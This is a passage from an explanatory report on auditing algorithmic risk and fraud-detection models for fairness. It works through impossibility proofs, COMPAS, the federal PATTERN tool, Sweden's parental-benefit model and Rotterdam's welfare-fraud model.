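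correct flags. For each correct flag there are $(1-\text{PPV})/\text{PPV}$ wrong ones. (With a precision of 60 percent, that is 40 wrong flags for every 60 correct ones.) Multiplying the two expressions gives the number of wrong flags, all of which fall on the $(1-p)N$ people without a new arrest. Dividing by that number cancels $N$ and leaves

$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}}\times(1-\text{FNR})$$

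For group A, with a base rate of 0.5, a precision of 0.6 and a false negative rate of 0.3, the false positive rate is $1 \times 0.667 \times 0.7$, or 47 percent, as in the table. If group B also has 1,200 people and the same precision and false negative rate, but a base rate of 0.3, the first factor falls to 0.43 and the false positive rate to 20 percent. The court then flags 420 members of group B, of whom 252 have a new arrest and 168 do not. Those 168 are 20 percent of the 840 members without a new arrest.

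The equation has no term for race or for how the system works. If two groups have different base rates and the same precision, they cannot have both the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate. The exception is a system whose flags are never wrong, because then the false positive rate is zero for both groups.

The cause is easier to see in a hypothetical court that can distinguish only two kinds of defendant, those with a 60 percent chance of a new arrest and those with a 20 percent chance, and that flags the first kind. Group A has 750 people at 60 percent and 250 at 20 percent, while group B has the reverse. The court treats everyone according to their own risk, yet it flags 300 of the 500 people in group A who will have no new arrest (60 percent) and only 100 of the 700 in group B (14 percent). Group A has more people at 60 percent, and the court can't tell which of them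 will be arrested again, so it wrongly flags more people in group A.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores without any threshold. They considered three conditions. The scores should be calibrated within each group, in the strict sense that, for example, 40 percent of the people with a score of 0.4 have a new arrest. The average score of people who will have a new arrest should be the same in both groups, and so should the average score of people who will not.

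Their proof is short. If the scores are calibrated, a group's scores add up to the number of its members with a new arrest, since 100 people with a score of 0.4 contribute 40 to both totals. Let $x$ be the average score of people without a new arrest and $y$ the average score of people with one. Then

$$(1-p)\,x + p\,y = p$$

This means $x = 1-y$ for a base rate of 0.5 and $x = \tfrac{3}{7}(1-y)$ for a base rate of 0.3. Both equations hold only if $y = 1$ and $x = 0$, which is perfect prediction. If the base rates are equal, there is only one equation, and imperfect predictions can also satisfy it. So a score can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates.

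Equal base rates make it possible to meet all three conditions, but a badly designed score can still fail them. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that a score can come close to meeting all three only if the base rates are nearly equal or the predictions nearly perfect. Their result does not depend on where the scores come from, so replacing the algorithm with a judge who estimates risks in their head would not remove the conflict.

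### What the proofs do not excuse

These results support Northpointe on one point. In Broward County's data, a tool that was equally precise for both races would have had some imbalance in its errors, so an imbalance alone does not show that the designers did anything wrong. But an agency might overreach by calling any gap a mathematical necessity.

However, the equation does not fix the size of the gap between the false positive rates. If precision in groups A and B rises from 0.6 to 0.9 and the false negative rate stays at 0.3, the false positive rates fall from 47 and 20 percent to about 8 and 3 percent. The ratio between them is still 2.3, because it depends only on the base rates, but the gap shrinks from 27 percentage points to 4. An auditor who reports only the ratio would miss that the gap has shrunk and that far fewer people are wrongly flagged.

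An agency can also choose which measure to leave unequal. Chouldechova considered lowering the false positive rate for Black defendants to the rate for white defendants while keeping precision equal. The tool would then have to miss about 70 percent of the Black defendants who were later rearrested, up from 28 percent. If the agency lets precision differ a little, it has much more freedom over the error rates. In the invented example, the court could have false positive and false negative rates of 30 percent in both groups if it accepted a precision of 70 percent in group A and 50 percent in group B. Flags would then be less reliable for members of group B, who could reasonably complain. One way to achieve this is to set a different threshold for each group, but that could itself be direct discrimination.

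Calibration can also hide bad treatment. *Fair and Unbiased Algorithmic Decision Making* (2019) warns that designers can manipulate a score so that it appears calibrated by ignoring information, and compares this with redlining, the old practice of refusing credit to whole neighbourhoods. Suppose that a group has 500 people with a 10 percent risk of a new arrest and 500 with a 50 percent risk, and that anyone scoring above 25 percent is flagged. A model with the right features flags only the second 500. If the designer removes the feature that separates the two halves, all 1,000 people score 30 percent and are flagged. The score is still perfectly calibrated, since 300 of the 1,000 will have a new arrest.

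The false positive rate in this example rises from 36 to 100 percent, which should alarm an auditor. But the auditor cannot tell from scores and outcomes alone whether the designer discarded information or never had any. To find out, the auditor needs to see which features were available.

The proofs also take the labels as given, so they don't establish whether the base rates are true. In Broward County the label was a new arrest, which depends on the police as well as on the defendant. A mistake in selecting the cases was enough to make the base rate in ProPublica's file wrong by nine points. If one group's recorded rate is too high, an auditor who accepts it will also accept an unjustified gap in false positives.

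### Which measure suits which decision

The best starting point is what a flag does to a person. If it brings a penalty, people who did nothing wrong have the most to lose, so the false positive rate matters most. Chouldechova analyzed a simple rule under which flagged people get a longer penalty than everyone else. Among people who do not reoffend, the difference in average penalty between two groups equals the extra penalty multiplied by the difference in their false positive rates. If Broward County had held every defendant with a medium or high score for 30 days and released the rest at once, Black defendants without a new arrest would have spent an average of 13.5 days in jail, and white ones 7 days. Real judges do not follow scores so mechanically, so these figures illustrate the effect of such a rule and do not describe actual jail time.

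If a flag brings help, the false negative rate matters more, because a hospital programme or an employment service can do much more harm by missing someone who needed it than by including someone who would have managed without it. For services with very few places, precision matters as well, because each place given to the wrong person is unavailable to someone else.

| Measure | Decisions it suits | Who tends to favour it |
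|---|---|---|
| Selection rate ratio | Hiring, admissions, or any decision whose labels are too unreliable to use | Employment lawyers and equality bodies |
| False positive rate | Detention, fraud investigations, stopped payments | Defendants, claimants, campaigners and journalists |
| False negative rate | Medical care, job support and other help | People who need the service; for crime, people worried about public safety |
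| Precision | Deciding where to send a limited number of staff | Agencies and vendors |
| Calibration | Decisions in which an official sees the score and weighs it | Psychologists, statisticians and vendors |

People often favour the measure that reflects their own role, and this does not make them dishonest. A fraud team wants to know how many of its visits will be wasted, while psychologists have long treated calibration as the standard test of a fair examination. Convenience also plays a part, because an agency that reviews every flag automatically knows its precision but can calculate a false positive rate only if it also learns the truth about people it never flagged. An auditor should be wary of a report that gives precision alone, since the false positive rate may be missing because nobody collected the data.

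Equal selection rates are harder to justify for predictions of crime or fraud. If the base rates really differ, equalizing selection rates means flagging people in one group at a lower risk than people in the other. Chouldechova left the measure out of her analysis for this reason. It is still useful as an early warning, and when the labels come from biased enforcement, it may be the only measure that the bias has not distorted.

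Before seeing any results, the auditor should write down the main measure, the reason for choosing it and the size of gap that would count as a problem. Amsterdam had to make such a choice for its own welfare-fraud model. If the choice is left until afterwards, an agency can calculate all five measures and publish whichever looks best, and a hostile auditor can publish whichever looks worst. The report should still include the other measures, because readers with different interests will want them and because the equation makes it easy to check the published figures for consistency.

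### Accuracy and the comparison with people

Overall accuracy, the share of all predictions that are correct, is a poor guide to fairness. In ProPublica's data it was 64 percent for Black defendants and 67 percent for white defendants, even though the kinds of error differed greatly between the two groups. Accuracy is also a poor guide to usefulness when the outcome is rare. For violent offences, the COMPAS score was right about 70 percent of the time, but predicting that no defendant would commit one would have been right 89 percent of the time. Only 20 percent of the people with a medium or high score for violence were later arrested for a violent offence.

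In *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (2018), the computer scientists Julia Dressel and Hany Farid tested whether COMPAS predicted reoffending better than ordinary people. They recruited 400 participants through an online marketplace for small jobs, showed each one 50 short descriptions of real defendants from ProPublica's data, and asked whether each defendant would commit another crime within two years. The participants were right 62 percent of the time on average, and COMPAS was right 65 percent of the time. Dressel and Farid also reported that a simple formula using only a person's age and number of previous convictions predicted about as well as COMPAS.

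equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances* said that the study was wrong to describe COMPAS as using 137 inputs, because most of those items record a person's needs and play no part in the risk score. It also complained that the researchers had not tested their results on an outside sample. Both complaints are reasonable, but the first does not help the company much, because a tool with far fewer inputs is even easier to replace with a formula that anyone can read.

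The experiment is weaker evidence about judges. Its participants saw a few relevant facts in a tidy paragraph, while a judge sees a person, a lawyer and a thick file, and may never learn how the case turned out. *Applying the Rules of Evidence to Expert Testimony About Risk* disputes how commentators have used the study. It argues that a valid risk assessment can correct the natural but mistaken belief that someone who was recently violent will probably be violent again, when most such people are not.

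Barenstein's correction makes all these accuracy figures less impressive. In the corrected file, COMPAS was right 65.8 percent of the time. But 63.8 percent of the defendants had no new arrest, so predicting that nobody would reoffend would have been almost as accurate. That comparison is a little unfair to COMPAS, because its purpose is to rank people. Given one defendant who reoffended and one who did not, it gave the higher score to the one who reoffended about 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance.

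Researchers still use the same data to argue about whether making an algorithm fairer makes it less accurate. Corbett-Davies and four colleagues, in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017), argued that the loss can be large. In the example with two kinds of defendant, lowering group A's false positive rate to 14 percent would mean removing the flag from about 570 people with a 60 percent risk, of whom the police would arrest about 340 again. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, reply that such calculations count arrests, not crimes. If police arrest Black people more readily, a model that matches the arrest records less closely may match actual crime more closely, in which case part of the apparent loss of accuracy is not real.

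This is a good objection to the size of the loss, but it does not show that there is none. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai also claim to separate the bias in the COMPAS data from the bias that the model adds. This claim should be treated with caution because they use ProPublica's file as if it were the tool's training data. The file describes people whom COMPAS had already scored, and the data that Northpointe used to build the tool are not public.

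### PATTERN and the federal prisons

Other tools besides COMPAS have uneven records. In a 2016 study cited by ProPublica, Jennifer Skeem and Christopher Lowenkamp examined the scores of 34,000 federal offenders on the tool that federal probation officers use after conviction. Black offenders scored higher on average, but Skeem and Lowenkamp concluded that bias was not the reason. According to Chouldechova, early tests found that this tool was calibrated by race but not by sex.

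The federal prison system's tool, PATTERN, has a different fault. Under the First Step Act of 2018, prisoners can earn time credits by taking part in courses and work. Those whom PATTERN puts in the minimum or low risk category can earn 15 days for every 30 days of participation, while others can earn only 10. Over a year, the difference is about 60 days. The score depends on factors such as age, criminal history, conduct in prison and completed programmes. PATTERN has separate versions for men and women, and for general and violent reoffending.

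The act requires an annual review, which makes PATTERN much easier to track over time than COMPAS. The National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024) examined 40,293 people who left federal prison in the year to September 2019. PATTERN ranked them well. When a person who reoffended was compared with one who did not, the reoffender had the higher score 74.5 to 77.6 percent of the time, depending on the version and the length of follow-up. But the general version overpredicted the risk of Black, Hispanic and Asian men and women relative to white ones, meaning that at the same score they were less likely to have a new arrest or return to federal custody.

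PATTERN is poorly calibrated, because the same score corresponds to different reoffending rates in different groups. Northpointe was in the opposite position. The complaint in Broward County was about error rates, and Black defendants there reoffended somewhat more often than white defendants in the same risk category. The impossibility results do not excuse PATTERN's failure, because a tool can be calibrated whatever the base rates are.

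The fault remains after several attempts to improve the tool. After a review in January 2021 found mistakes in how PATTERN scored its items, the government rebuilt it and adopted the new version in April 2022. The National Institute of Justice reported that rebuilding the tool did not worsen the racial differences but did not solve them either. The Department of Justice also moved the boundaries between the risk categories, which reduced the tool's racial impact. This change helps people near a boundary, but it cannot make equal scores correspond to equal risks. Adjusting the scores by race could do so, but it would mean treating prisoners differently because of their race.

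The institute hired two outside consultants, Rhys Hester and Ryan Labrecque, for this review. They also co-wrote *Revalidation of the first step act risk assessment* (Labrecque, Hester and Gwinn, 2025), a journal article that tests PATTERN's accuracy and racial neutrality, so the article and the official review are not independent.

In September 2023 the Federal Bureau of Prisons began working with the University of California, Berkeley, on a way to record new convictions instead of new arrests. The institute hopes that a tool trained on convictions would treat the groups more evenly, but in its 2024 review it could not say when the data would be ready. Conviction data would exclude arrests that did not lead to a conviction, but would still miss offences that the police never solved.

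## Checking the records against what really happened

Most measures of unfairness require the auditor to know which flags were correct. The agency's files usually record this only for people the old procedure picked out, so selective labels can distort an audit as easily as training.

Suppose groups A and B make mistakes on their claims equally often, but staff used to investigate a random half of A and a random tenth of B. An auditor compares two new models, each of which flags 200 people. The first flags 100 from each group. The second repeats the old bias and flags 160 from A and 40 from B. Both are right half the time in each group, so each would find 100 mistakes. But the auditor counts a flag as correct only if the file records a mistake. The first model is therefore credited with 30 mistakes (half of the 50 in A and a tenth of the 50 in B) and the second with 42 (half of the 80 in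 A and a tenth of the 20 in B), so the model that repeats the old bias scores higher.

As with training data, leaving out people who were not investigated works only if staff chose whom to investigate at random within each group, which they seldom do. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives the example of bail. When a judge detains a defendant, nobody can learn whether that person would have come to court or committed another crime, which is what a risk score is supposed to predict. Child-protection hotlines have a similar gap. According to *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021), the outcome is known only if the call handler decides to take the case further.

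The gap is worse if officials are good at their jobs. Suppose a judge sees many defendants with two earlier convictions, releases those who bring a letter from an employer, and detains the others. The police rearrest 20 percent of those released. If the file doesn't mention letters, a model will estimate a 20 percent risk for everyone with two convictions, which is too low for those the judge detained.

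Statisticians often correct a skewed sample by giving extra weight to the kinds of people it underrepresents. This can't account for information that an official saw but nobody recorded, such as a letter. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) warned in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* that such corrections often fail even if the file contains everything the official saw. For example, if judges detain every defendant with a certain record, there are no released defendants of that kind to give extra weight to.

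An auditor can always calculate a range. If judges release 70 percent of a group and the police rearrest 20 percent of those released, the rate for the whole group is at least 14 percent (if none of the detained people would have been rearrested) and at most 44 percent (if all of them would). *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) also gives only partial answers where a judge may have seen more than the file contains. A range that wide rarely settles an argument about discrimination, but a random sample like the one Sweden had can.

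### Sweden's parental-benefit model

Sweden compensates parents who miss work to look after a sick child. The Social Insurance Agency, Försäkringskassan, usually pays based on what parents write in their application, and it used a model to pick out applications to check with employers and preschools. In 2018 ISF, the inspectorate that supervises the agency, concluded that the model did not treat people equally. The agency rejected this conclusion and refused to give reporters the data. The inspectorate released its copy, and Lighthouse Reports' *How we investigated Sweden’s Suspicion Machine* describes what the reporters found in it.

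The data cover 6,129 people whom the agency investigated in 2017 and record whether it found a mistake. The model had chosen 5,082 of them, and the other 1,047 came from a random draw. The random sample makes the audit possible because nobody chose these people on suspicion. The share of men or women in it who had made a mistake is therefore an estimate for all the men or women who applied, including those whom nobody checked. Men made up 43.94 percent of the sample, so about 429,600 of the 977,730 applicants were probably men. Multiplying that number by the share of sampled men who had made no mistake gives an estimate of how many men did nothing wrong. Dividing the number of wrongly flagged men by that estimate gives the false positive rate for men.

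| | Chance of selection | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women compared with men | 1.5 times | 1.7 times | 0.93 times |
| Foreign background compared with Swedish | 2.5 times | 2.4 times | 1.20 times |
| No university degree compared with a degree | 3.3 times | over 3 times | 1.19 times |
| Income below the median compared with above | 3.0 times | over 3 times | 1.09 times |

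"Foreign background" here means that a person, or both of their parents, was born abroad.

The result is clearest for women. In the random sample they made no more mistakes than men, yet the model selected them more often and was right about them less often. Among people who had made mistakes, it missed a larger share of the men than of the women. Every measure shows bias against women, and the impossibility proofs can't justify it because they apply only where base rates differ.

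For people of foreign background, the measures conflict. Flags on them were correct more often, but those who had done nothing wrong were still much more likely to face an investigation. Invented figures that roughly reproduce the published ratios show how both can be true:

| | Swedish background | Foreign background |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 80,000 | 20,000 |
| Applicants with a mistake | 24,000 (30%) | 9,600 (48%) |
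| Selected by the model | 400 | 250 |
| Selected, with a mistake | 240 | 180 |
| Selected, without a mistake | 160 | 70 |
| Precision | 60% | 72% |
| False positive rate | 0.29% | 0.67% |

Only 28 percent of the flags on the second group are wrong, compared with 40 percent for the first. But the model flags the second group so much more often that a larger share of its blameless members are investigated. The example's difference in base rates also has support in the real data. If the model was right about most of the people it chose, as the agency's figures suggest, the published ratios are consistent only if people of foreign background made more mistakes in the random sample as well.

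The agency could therefore say that it did not investigate people of foreign background on weaker evidence. A parent from that group who filled in every form correctly could reply that they were still 2.4 times as likely to be investigated as a Swedish parent who did the same. Both would be right, much as in the dispute over COMPAS, and even a well-built model would have left some gap between the groups. People of foreign background were selected 2.5 times as often and made mistakes 1.6 times as often (in the invented figures), but the model isn't necessarily to blame for the difference between those ratios. When only the top half a percent of applicants pass the threshold, a moderate difference in risk can produce a larger difference in selection.

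### How much 1,047 cases can show

The random sample contains 460 men and 587 women. The margin of error for the difference between two groups, at the usual 95 percent level, is

$$1.96\sqrt{p(1-p)\left(\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_2}\right)}$$

where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the sizes of the groups and $p$ is the overall share with a mistake. Försäkringskassan's *Felaktiga utbetalningar av tillfällig föräldrapenning* (2018), a report on wrong payments of this benefit, records wrong information in 359 of 1,065 random checks in 2017, or 34 percent. (The agency counted applications here, not people.) With that value the margin is 5.8 percentage points.

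So the finding that women made no more mistakes than men means only that any difference was too small for this sample to detect. Even if the two rates in the sample were identical, the true rates could be about 36 percent for women and 30.5 percent for men. Women would then make mistakes 1.2 times as often as men, which seems too small a difference to explain why they were investigated 1.5 times as often, especially since the flags on women were also less reliable. The auditor has to estimate the number of female applicants from the same sample, so the 1.5 is also uncertain and could be anywhere from roughly 1.3 to 1.7.

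Independent evidence from an older experiment makes it less likely that women were the worse offenders. *Excess use of Temporary Parental Benefit* (2007), based on a randomised study from spring 2006, estimated that 19 percent of women's use of the benefit was unjustified, compared with 28 percent of men's. However, the study measured how much of the benefit people overused, not how many applications contained a mistake, and the two samples are 11 years apart.

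The rate of mistakes is harder to estimate for smaller groups. A group that makes up 5 percent of applicants would have about 52 people in the sample, and its estimated rate would be uncertain by 13 percentage points in either direction. The agency could reduce that to 5 points by drawing extra cases from the group until it had about 340 people.

The agency made 93,150 random checks in 2013, 9,628 in 2015 and only 1,065 in 2017, as it moved staff to cases chosen by the model. It kept a few random checks to estimate how common errors were and adjust the model. If it had still been making as many as in 2015, the margin of error for men and women would have been under 2 points. Making fewer checks saves staff time and avoids troubling people who have done nothing suspicious, but a call to an employer and a preschool is a small imposition. Random checks would be harder to use for detention, because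 few courts would agree to release defendants at random to improve an audit.

A random sample can also mislead if the agency changes what it records. The share of random checks with an error jumped from 10 percent in 2014 to 35 percent in 2015 because the agency had begun to register every error, however small. Combining those years would be misleading. The size of each mistake also matters. When the agency reviewed 1,013 random applications in late 2017, it found that 269 would have led to a wrong payment, and in 40 of those the mistake was a matter of minutes. A comparison that counts every mistake equally would not show whether one group's mistakes were mostly trivial.

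### The test the agency set itself

After the inspectorate's criticism, the agency designed its own fairness procedure. Step one compares a group's share of the people chosen by the model with its share of the random sample. The model fails if the share has doubled or halved, or has moved by more than 30 percentage points. Step two applies only to groups for which the model failed step one. It compares the group's share of the people chosen with its share of the correct choices, and the model fails if the two differ by more than 10 percentage points. If the model fails both steps, a unit in the legal department decides whether the agency can use it anyway.

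Lighthouse Reports ran the 2017 data through both steps. Only people with a university education failed step one, because their share had halved. They then passed step two, so the agency would not have had to change anything. People without a degree passed step one even though their overrepresentation is the same disparity, and the result should not depend on which of the two groups is tested.

The limits are very loose. The share of men could fall from 44 percent to just over 22 percent without breaching them, which would mean investigating about three and a half women for every man. A group with 20 percent of the applicants could make up almost 40 percent of those chosen, making its members nearly 2.7 times as likely to be investigated as everyone else.

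Step two is no stricter. Suppose the model chooses 500 people from each of two groups and is right about 246 in the first and 354 in the second. The first group makes up 50 percent of the people chosen and 41 percent of the 600 correct choices. The difference is 9 points, so the group passes, even though the model's precision is 49 percent for the first group and 71 percent for the second. A group that made up 9 percent of the people chosen would pass even if the model were wrong about every one of those choices. Comparing the groups' precision directly, with a margin of error, would expose both problems and require no more data.

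The agency did not dispute the reporters' analysis, but answered that being wrongly selected more often is not a disadvantage because a human investigator always makes the final decision. Yet Lighthouse Reports (2024) noted that payments could be held up during an investigation, and the applicants with the highest scores went straight to a department that deals with suspected crime. The department's investigators could go through a person's social media accounts, obtain data from schools and banks, and interview neighbours, according to Amnesty International's *Sweden* (2024). That is a much heavier burden than the one-day delay DWP reports for its advances. The agency's claim that the model beat random selection had better support. In 2017 it found errors for 64 percent of the people chosen by the model, against 34 percent of the applications in the random checks.

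In June 2025 Sweden's data protection authority, IMY, opened an inspection of the welfare agency's model. The agency replied on 5 September that it had stopped using the model a little over a month earlier and had no current plans to bring it back. IMY closed the case on 18 November because the processing it had meant to examine had stopped (*Beslut efter tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen*, 2025). In Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model*, the agency said it wanted to assess whether the model complied with the EU's AI Act. It also said it now received data from employers on staff absences, which it expected to be fairly accurate. These data relate directly to whether a parent stayed home from work, so the agency has less need to guess. But IMY never ruled on whether the model had been lawful, and the withdrawal was not an admission that the model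 had discriminated.

### Comparing success rates

Many agencies have no random sample, and the obvious substitute is to count the people they have caught. The Swedish agency still does this when it describes fraudsters. Försäkringskassan's *Bidragsbrott* (2025) reports that people born abroad are 2.1 times as common among those suspected of cheating on this benefit as among other applicants. The report does not separate suspects found by the model from those found in other ways. A model that selected people of foreign background 2.5 times as often could produce a figure of that size even if both groups were equally honest. Försäkringskassan (2024) conceded that it doesn't detect every suspected crime and that its statistics depend on which cases it chooses to report to the police.

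An outcome test makes better use of the same files by comparing how often checks on each group of selected people find something. If checks on one group find something less often, officials may be checking its members on weaker grounds. The test needs no information about people who were not checked, but it is rarely used. Riksrevisionen's *Etnisk diskriminering* (2026), a report by Sweden's national audit office on seven government agencies, found that only the police had statistically compared outcomes to look for ethnic discrimination. Their work included an analysis of how often checks on individuals had found what the police were looking for.

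Success rates can differ between groups even without discrimination. Suppose an agency investigates everyone whose risk of a mistake is above 50 percent, whatever their group. In group A it investigates 100 people with a risk of 55 percent and 100 with a risk of 95 percent, and finds mistakes in 75 percent of cases. In group B it investigates 200 people with a risk of 55 percent, and finds mistakes in 55 percent. Judged by the outcome test, the agency seems too quick to investigate group B, but it used the same threshold for both groups.

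The test can also miss real discrimination. The agency might investigate people in A when their risk is above 30 percent, but people in B only when it is above 50 percent. If it investigates 100 people in A with a risk of 35 percent, 100 in A with a risk of 85 percent, and 200 in B with a risk of 60 percent, it would find mistakes in 60 percent of the cases in both groups. Yet the 100 people in A with a risk of 35 percent would not have been investigated if they had belonged to B.

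Economists call this the infra-marginality problem. To learn whether two groups face the same threshold, an auditor should compare the people who barely crossed it, but a success rate averages over everyone above it. Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2017) studied 4.5 million police stops in North Carolina and concluded that the problem can make the outcome test misleading in practice.

Auditors of a model have an advantage here over auditors of police officers, because a model gives each case a score. They can compare success rates between groups using only the cases just above the threshold, say from 0.30 to 0.35. An overall success rate far above the threshold shows that this is necessary, because it means that most of the people flagged were far from the threshold. The Swedish data contained no scores, so the reporters could not make this comparison, and without the random sample the slightly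 lower precision for women would have been weak evidence.

Outcome tests also fail if investigators search some people more thoroughly than others, because a longer search finds more. If the agency records the time spent on each case, auditors can use it as a rough indication of how thorough each search was.

### Lenient and strict judges

Courts often assign cases to whichever judge is on duty. If that is close to random, each judge sees a similar mix of defendants, and researchers can use differences between judges in place of an experiment that releases defendants at random, which nobody would allow. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022) used this idea in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, a study of New York City.

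Suppose a strict judge releases 60 percent of the defendants in one group, and 12 percent of those released commit an offence before trial. A lenient judge releases 90 percent, with an offence rate of 18 percent. Each extra 10 points in the release rate adds 2 points to the offence rate. Extending this trend to a judge who releases everybody gives an offence rate of 20 percent, an estimate of the average risk in the whole group, including the people whom real judges detained. The auditor repeats this for each race. Like Sweden's random sample, these averages let the auditor compare how judges treat defendants who pose the same risk.

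Arnold, Dobbie and Hull concluded that about two-thirds of the gap in release rates between white and Black defendants remained when comparing defendants with the same potential for pretrial misconduct. In a companion paper from 2021, *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, they applied the method to a model that had no information about race. The model recommended release 8 percentage points more often for white defendants than for Black defendants with the same potential.

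The line is least reliable at its end, which covers the 10 percent of defendants whom even the lenient judge would not release. They may be much more dangerous than the trend suggests. If none of them would offend, the whole group's average offending rate is 16.2 percent, and if all of them would, it is 26.2 percent. An auditor should fit a curve as well as a straight line and be suspicious if the two give very different answers.

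This is why the method suits bail better than fraud. Some judges release almost everybody, so an auditor has to extend the line only a short way to estimate what would happen if everybody were released. The Swedish agency checked 0.5 percent of applications in 2017. Even if some of its investigators had checked twice that share, an auditor would have to extend the line from 1 percent to 100 percent.

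The method also fails if the assignment isn't random. An auditor can test this by comparing the ages, charges and criminal records of the defendants each judge received, which should differ only by chance. A less visible problem is that lenient judges may also set different conditions, such as electronic tagging, that change how people behave after release. The auditor would then be measuring the effect of the tag along with the defendant's risk.

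### Rearrest, fraud and other stand-ins for the truth

A random sample or a well-designed comparison of judges still relies on the outcome recorded in the file. In criminal justice this is usually a new arrest, which misses people who reoffend without getting caught.

In a hypothetical example, groups A and B each contain 1,000 people, 400 of whom commit another crime. In each group, a tool flags 300 of those 400 and 150 of the other 600, so it treats the groups identically. But the police arrest half of the reoffenders in A, where they patrol heavily, and only 30 percent of those in B.

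| | The truth, both groups | Arrest records, group A | Arrest records, group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 40% | 20% | 12% |
| False positive rate | 25% | 38% | 41% |
| Precision | 67% | 33% | 20% |

Both groups look less criminal than they are, and the tool looks less accurate. The direction of the bias may be surprising. One might expect heavy policing to make the tool look unfair to A, but the records make it look a little harsher on B, because more of B's reoffenders got away and therefore count as wrongly flagged. If the police in Broward County arrested Black reoffenders more readily than white ones, this error in the label would by itself have narrowed ProPublica's gap in false positive rates, not created it. (Heavy policing also gives people longer arrest records, which raise their scores. The example leaves that out.)

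It also helps to separate crimes that the police discover from crimes that victims report. If a gap is wide for drug possession and narrow for burglary, policing probably explains a good deal of it. Convictions, which the federal prisons hope to use as the label for PATTERN, also depend on the decisions of prosecutors and courts.

Fraud is just as hard to define. The Swedish agency estimated how much of the parental benefit it loses to cheating by taking a random sample of applications and counting any with two or more wrongly paid days as fraud. It did not investigate whether the parents had meant to deceive. By that definition, nearly a quarter of the applications with mistakes were fraudulent. Lighthouse Reports calculated that a threshold of four days would reduce the share to just over 6 percent.

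The number in court records is much smaller. The agency investigated 5,520 suspected frauds in this benefit in 2022 and referred 1,686 to the police. In 2023, prosecutors reported the outcomes of 1,054 cases, 249 of which ended in a conviction or a plea bargain. Others may also be guilty, since Försäkringskassan says the police investigate relatively few of the cases it reports. The two-day rule probably counts some careless parents as cheats, while convictions leave out cheats who weren't prosecuted. An auditor who can get both labels should use each to calculate the gap between groups. If women fare worse under both, the agency can't attribute the gap to how fraud was defined.

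## Testing and reading the model itself

An auditor who can run a model can take one person's file, change a single detail and see what happens to the score. This works even if the records don't contain the right cases to compare and nobody knows whether that person broke any rules. Lighthouse Reports tested Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model this way because its reporters had the model and its training data but not the labels.

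### How Rotterdam's model worked

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam ranked its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients with a model that the consultancy Accenture had helped build. The model used 315 features, including age, sex, neighbourhood, language skills and caseworkers' comments on people's appearance. Lighthouse Reports' *Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination* (2023) also lists how often someone had emailed the city and whether they played sports. The label "fraud" covered honest mistakes as well as deliberate cheating.

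The model consists of 500 decision trees, each with up to nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether the person is a woman. The computer built the trees one after another, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. Together they produce a score between 0 and 1. A feature's effect depends on the person's other features, so being a woman can raise one person's score a lot and another's hardly at all.

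People in the top 10 percent could expect an investigation. Some only had to send in bank statements or proof of address. Others had a home visit, in which investigators reportedly searched the laundry and counted toothbrushes.

### Changing one trait for everyone

The reporters first compared groups of real people in the training file, such as women and men. They then made two copies of the file, listed everyone as a man in one and as a woman in the other, and scored both. This paired test compared each of the roughly 12,700 people in the file with an otherwise identical version of themselves. The reporters set the threshold at the score that 10 percent of the people in the original file exceeded.

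| Trait | Comparing real people | Changing only this trait |
|---|---|---|
| Being a woman | Average score 0.01 higher | Average score almost 0.02 higher |
| Being a parent | 1.7 times as common among those flagged as in the file | With one child, 1.09 times the normal share flagged |
| Not having passed the Dutch language requirement | Almost 2 times as likely to get a flag | More than 1.5 times as likely, compared with having passed 720 days earlier |

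Comparing real people shows which group gets higher scores, whatever the reason. Changing one trait shows whether that trait itself affects the score, which is closer to the legal question of direct discrimination.

The parents' result is easier to understand because parents in the file also tended to have other features that raised their scores, such as a past relationship. When the reporters held those features constant, most of the gap disappeared.

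For women the gap grew. To see how that can happen, write $f(s,x)$ for the score of someone with sex $s$ and other features $x$. The average gap between real women and real men is then the sum of two parts:

$$E[f(\text{woman},X)-f(\text{man},X)\mid \text{women}]$$

$$+\;E[f(\text{man},X)\mid \text{women}]-E[f(\text{man},X)\mid \text{men}]$$

The first line is the effect of the sex field on the women in the file. The second is the difference that would remain if the model treated everybody as a man, so it comes from the other features. In Rotterdam the first line was about 0.02 and the total about 0.01, so the second was about −0.01. That last figure is approximate because the reporters averaged the first line over everyone in the file, not just the women. The women's other features lowered their scores and offset about half of the penalty for being a woman. Lighthouse Reports suggested that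 the women might have had better Dutch, but did not establish the cause.

In a second, artificial file that imitated the training data, the gap between groups was reversed, with the model flagging men slightly more often than women. Changing a person from man to woman still raised the score, so an auditor who had only compared the groups would have missed the penalty for being a woman.

A difference of 0.01 or 0.02 can affect many people because their scores are close to the threshold. Lighthouse Reports calculated that the model flagged women 1.25 times as often as men. Age had a much larger effect. Changing only age could move the average score from 0.45 to 0.559, with younger people scoring higher.

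About 20 features concerned language. When the reporters changed all the features measuring Dutch skills at once, people with poor Dutch were about 2.2 times as likely to cross the threshold as people with good Dutch. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights regards selecting people by language as indirect discrimination based on origin. Rotterdam eventually agreed that the language features were an unacceptable proxy for a migrant background, though it pointed out that some residents born in the Netherlands also read and write poorly.

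The model flagged people less often than average if their recorded language was Turkish, and more often if their language code was "0". The city admitted that it did not know what that code meant.

### Combining traits

Nobody can test every combination of 315 features, so Lighthouse Reports chose combinations based on its own results for single traits and on interviews with more than a dozen people who had been investigated.

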